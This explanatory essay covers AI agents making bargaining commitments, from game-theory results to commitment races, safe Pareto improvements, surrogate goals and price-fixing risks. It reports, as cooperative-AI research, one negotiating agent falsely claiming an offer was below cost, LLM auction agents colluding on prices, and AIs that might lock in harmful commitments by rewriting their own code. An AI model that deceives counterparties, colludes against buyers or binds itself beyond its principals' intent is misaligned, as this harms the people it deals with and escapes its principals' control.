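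In 1982 Vincent Crawford published a model in which attempts to commit may fail. Each side makes a demand, then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford proved that the two sides can fail to agree, and that if a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of no agreement.

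It may seem odd that weak commitments make some risk unavoidable. To see why, suppose an attempt to lock in a gain of 40 euros succeeds with probability *z*, and both sides then see which attempts worked. (This is simpler than Crawford's model, where they can also bluff about the cost of backing down.) If the other side is trying, an agent that also tries gains an average of

30(1 − *z*²),

while an agent that stays flexible gains 30 − 10*z*. Trying is better whenever *z* is below one third. It is also better if the other side stays flexible, so both agents try. When *z* is 30%, they lose 9% of deals and average 27.30 euros each. If commitments always worked, an agent that expected the other to lock in would do better to give way.

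The loss shrinks as commitments get weaker. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur proves that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that would give each side 30 euros here if they had equal bargaining power. It may also help if the parties know each other. In the later model in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, "familiar bargainers" agree immediately, while other equilibria involve delay.

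### The rush to commit first

An agent that locks in first can get 40 euros, so it has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AIs will commit before they have learned enough about each other or thought enough about their commitments. They may not mean to be greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they define fairness differently and end up at war when they meet years later.

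The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the pay-first example. The buyer's agent might think it fair to split the gain equally, at a price of 110 euros, while the seller's agent thinks it fair to charge the 120 euros that other buyers paid last week. If both have committed to refusing prices they consider unfair, there is no deal.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might see this coming too late, because they are under pressure to commit before thinking it through. One objection is that people rarely make such devastating commitments. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make one by changing its code. But the incentive to rush depends on others giving in. If most counterparties refuse to reward ultimatums, an agent that makes them will mostly lose deals.

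Crawford's and Tatur's results are proofs about simplified models. The idea that AIs will race to commit is a conjecture, and *The Commitment Races problem* describes its claims as "weakly held".

Experiments with AI agents offer little evidence either way. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the buyer's final offer was 26 and the seller's was 34. The seller's agent, Claude Sonnet 5, refused 26, falsely claiming it was below cost, and both sides got nothing. Incompatible demands can ruin a deal between current models, but neither agent had committed itself to its offer or hurried to do so. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning tests of whether models endorse hasty commitments.

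### Conditions, disclosure and cancellation

One remedy is to make commitments depend on what the other side does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that an unconditional commitment can't solve the prisoner's dilemma but a conditional one can, as when programs cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return. But a condition can also make a threat more precise, as in "pay 139 euros or I will tell other sellers to avoid you".

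A contract that takes effect only when both sides sign is safer, because neither side can use it to impose a demand. This protection fails if either side also binds itself elsewhere, as Schelling's buyer does with the bet.

The agents could also disclose their plans before committing to anything. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study players who can credibly reveal their plans and then jointly commit to something based on them. They prove that whenever sensible play could lead to a wasteful outcome, such players can find an arrangement that protects both. For instance, if both agents in the example credibly reveal that they were about to demand 40 euros, they can agree to trade at 110 instead. The disclosure has to be credible because an agent would otherwise have a reason to invent a tougher plan.

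However, waiting to learn more can make a deal impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. For example, a buyer and seller might both welcome a fixed price for next year's deliveries, but once they know whether costs will rise or fall, one of them will refuse.

A cancellation period would let agents withdraw demands that clash. If only one side promises to withdraw, the other can exploit that promise by demanding 40 euros and waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes this point about AIs that would revoke a commitment when they see an incompatible one, and suggests that AIs may therefore stick to unconditional demands. A marketplace could instead cancel both demands automatically and make the agents start again. The rule should cover only demands made before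 a deal, since a seller allowed to cancel after being paid could keep the money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

These remedies can change who gets the better deal, so an agent that expects to win may reject them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to agents' instructions that never leave either principal worse off, however the agents would have played under the original instructions.

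In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to demand it. If both send an army to make the demand, they go to war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, but to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but a clash no longer kills anyone.

The buyer and seller could do something similar. They tell their agents to bargain as if a clash meant no deal, but arrange for a program to complete the sale at 110 euros if the agents do clash. The gains in euros, with the buyer's first, are:

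| What the agents do | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither locks in a demand** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| **Only the buyer's agent does** | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| **Only the seller's agent does** | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| **Both do** | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

The agents must actually bargain as if a clash were worth nothing. An agent that took the 110-euro sale into account would always lock in, because locking in would earn it 40 or 30 euros instead of 30 or 20. A seller who would have made 40 euros against a flexible buyer might then get only 30, so the change would no longer be safe.

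Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that each side can see the other's instructions, and that these instructions are binding and apply only if the other side adopts matching ones. They also assume that the agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels, and that they ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does.

Even then, a principal who knows about the safety net might tell the agent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks counterparties will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It says it is still unclear exactly what they would need to check.

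It is hard to prove that an agent cares about something its principal doesn't. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by bringing in an outsider. In the pay-first example, the buyer and seller would agree to trade even after a clash, but give the whole 60-euro gain to the outsider. A clash would still be worth nothing to either of them, so their agents would have no reason to change how they bargain.

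The outsider pays for this right in advance. If each agent locks in with probability one third, the right is worth 60/9, or 6.67 euros. The buyer and seller each receive half of that, which raises each one's average gain from 26.67 to 30 euros. The price must stay secret until the agents have finished, because knowing it might influence them.

There may also be several safe improvements. The buyer would prefer a fallback price of 105 euros and the seller 115, so they could fight over the fallback price instead. In simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements available more often, but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

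In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against threats using language models. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. If the owner's agent cares as much about stopping the company from burning that amount of money as about stopping the rumors, the company can threaten to burn the money instead, which wouldn't harm the restaurant if carried out.

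Across 101 scenarios, a simple prompt did poorly at making agents respond the same way to both kinds of threat. Additional training worked much better, as did translating each unusual threat into an ordinary one before the agent responded. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. The experiment tested only how agents respond, not whether people making threats would believe that agents respond this way and switch to the harmless kind.

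### Harm to people outside the deal

An arrangement that is safe for both parties can still hurt other people. If two sellers use one to avoid a price war, their customers pay more.

Bonds could also make price-fixing more stable. Suppose two sellers, whose costs are 80 euros per item, compete for 100 buyers who each want one item, and competition keeps the price at 85 euros. The sellers agree to charge 130 and take 50 buyers each, which earns each of them 2,500 euros. A seller who secretly cut the price to 129 could win all 100 buyers and earn 4,900. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, so this temptation to cheat helps protect buyers. But if each seller puts up a bond of more than 2,400 euros that it loses by charging less than 130, neither gains by cheating, and the buyers pay 4,500 euros more in total than they would under competition.

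Agents may try to collude even without such a device. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which another model rated the agents' conduct for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. These are older models, and the score is one model's rating rather than a legal finding. Still, agents willing to collude would presumably find it easier if a program could punish any agent that broke the agreement.

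### Who can afford to commit?

Schelling stressed that not everyone is equally able to commit. He imagined a society in which only some people belong to a group whose oaths are binding. Members can make final offers, while everyone else's offers are known to be negotiable. A large company that can post bonds and prove what its agent is running would have the same advantage over a customer who can't. In the example, the company gets 40 of the 60 euros, or nearly all 60 if it demands more.

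Small sellers may lose out even when nobody makes an ultimatum, because large bonds shut out those who can't afford them. Fixed-cost checks also take a larger share of the profit on small deals. A 1.28-euro check takes about 6% of a 20-euro profit, but 64% of a 2-euro profit. A marketplace could help by pooling bonds or paying for checks, though this would give it some power over the sellers who relied on it.

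Weakness can occasionally be an advantage. A seller can't push a buyer to pay 101 euros if the buyer can show that they have only 100. Schelling also observed that the other side's commitment can't deter someone who can't receive messages, so the other side may have to hold back.

### The deals that distrust prevents

Even with these drawbacks, agents might do worse without the power to commit. In the pay-first example, a buyer who distrusts the seller won't pay, so the two sides lose the entire 60-euro gain. If a bond guaranteed delivery but also let both sides lock in demands, they would lose one deal in nine and still gain an average of 53 euros between them.

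Current models do seem to need help cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, only once. In CT-Bench, programmatic contracts helped players cooperate. Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian (2025) also report in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that learning agents earned higher returns when they could choose to commit to their proposed plans. But none of these experiments was designed to measure how often agents would lock themselves into incompatible demands.

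The case for commitment is weaker where buyers are already well protected, for example by a card company that refunds them if nothing arrives. A bond then adds little trust, but the seller can still use it to back an ultimatum. The case is also weaker when a clash does more damage than a missed sale. If each successful deal creates 60 euros and each clash destroys 1,000, one clash for every 16 successful deals wipes out the gains.
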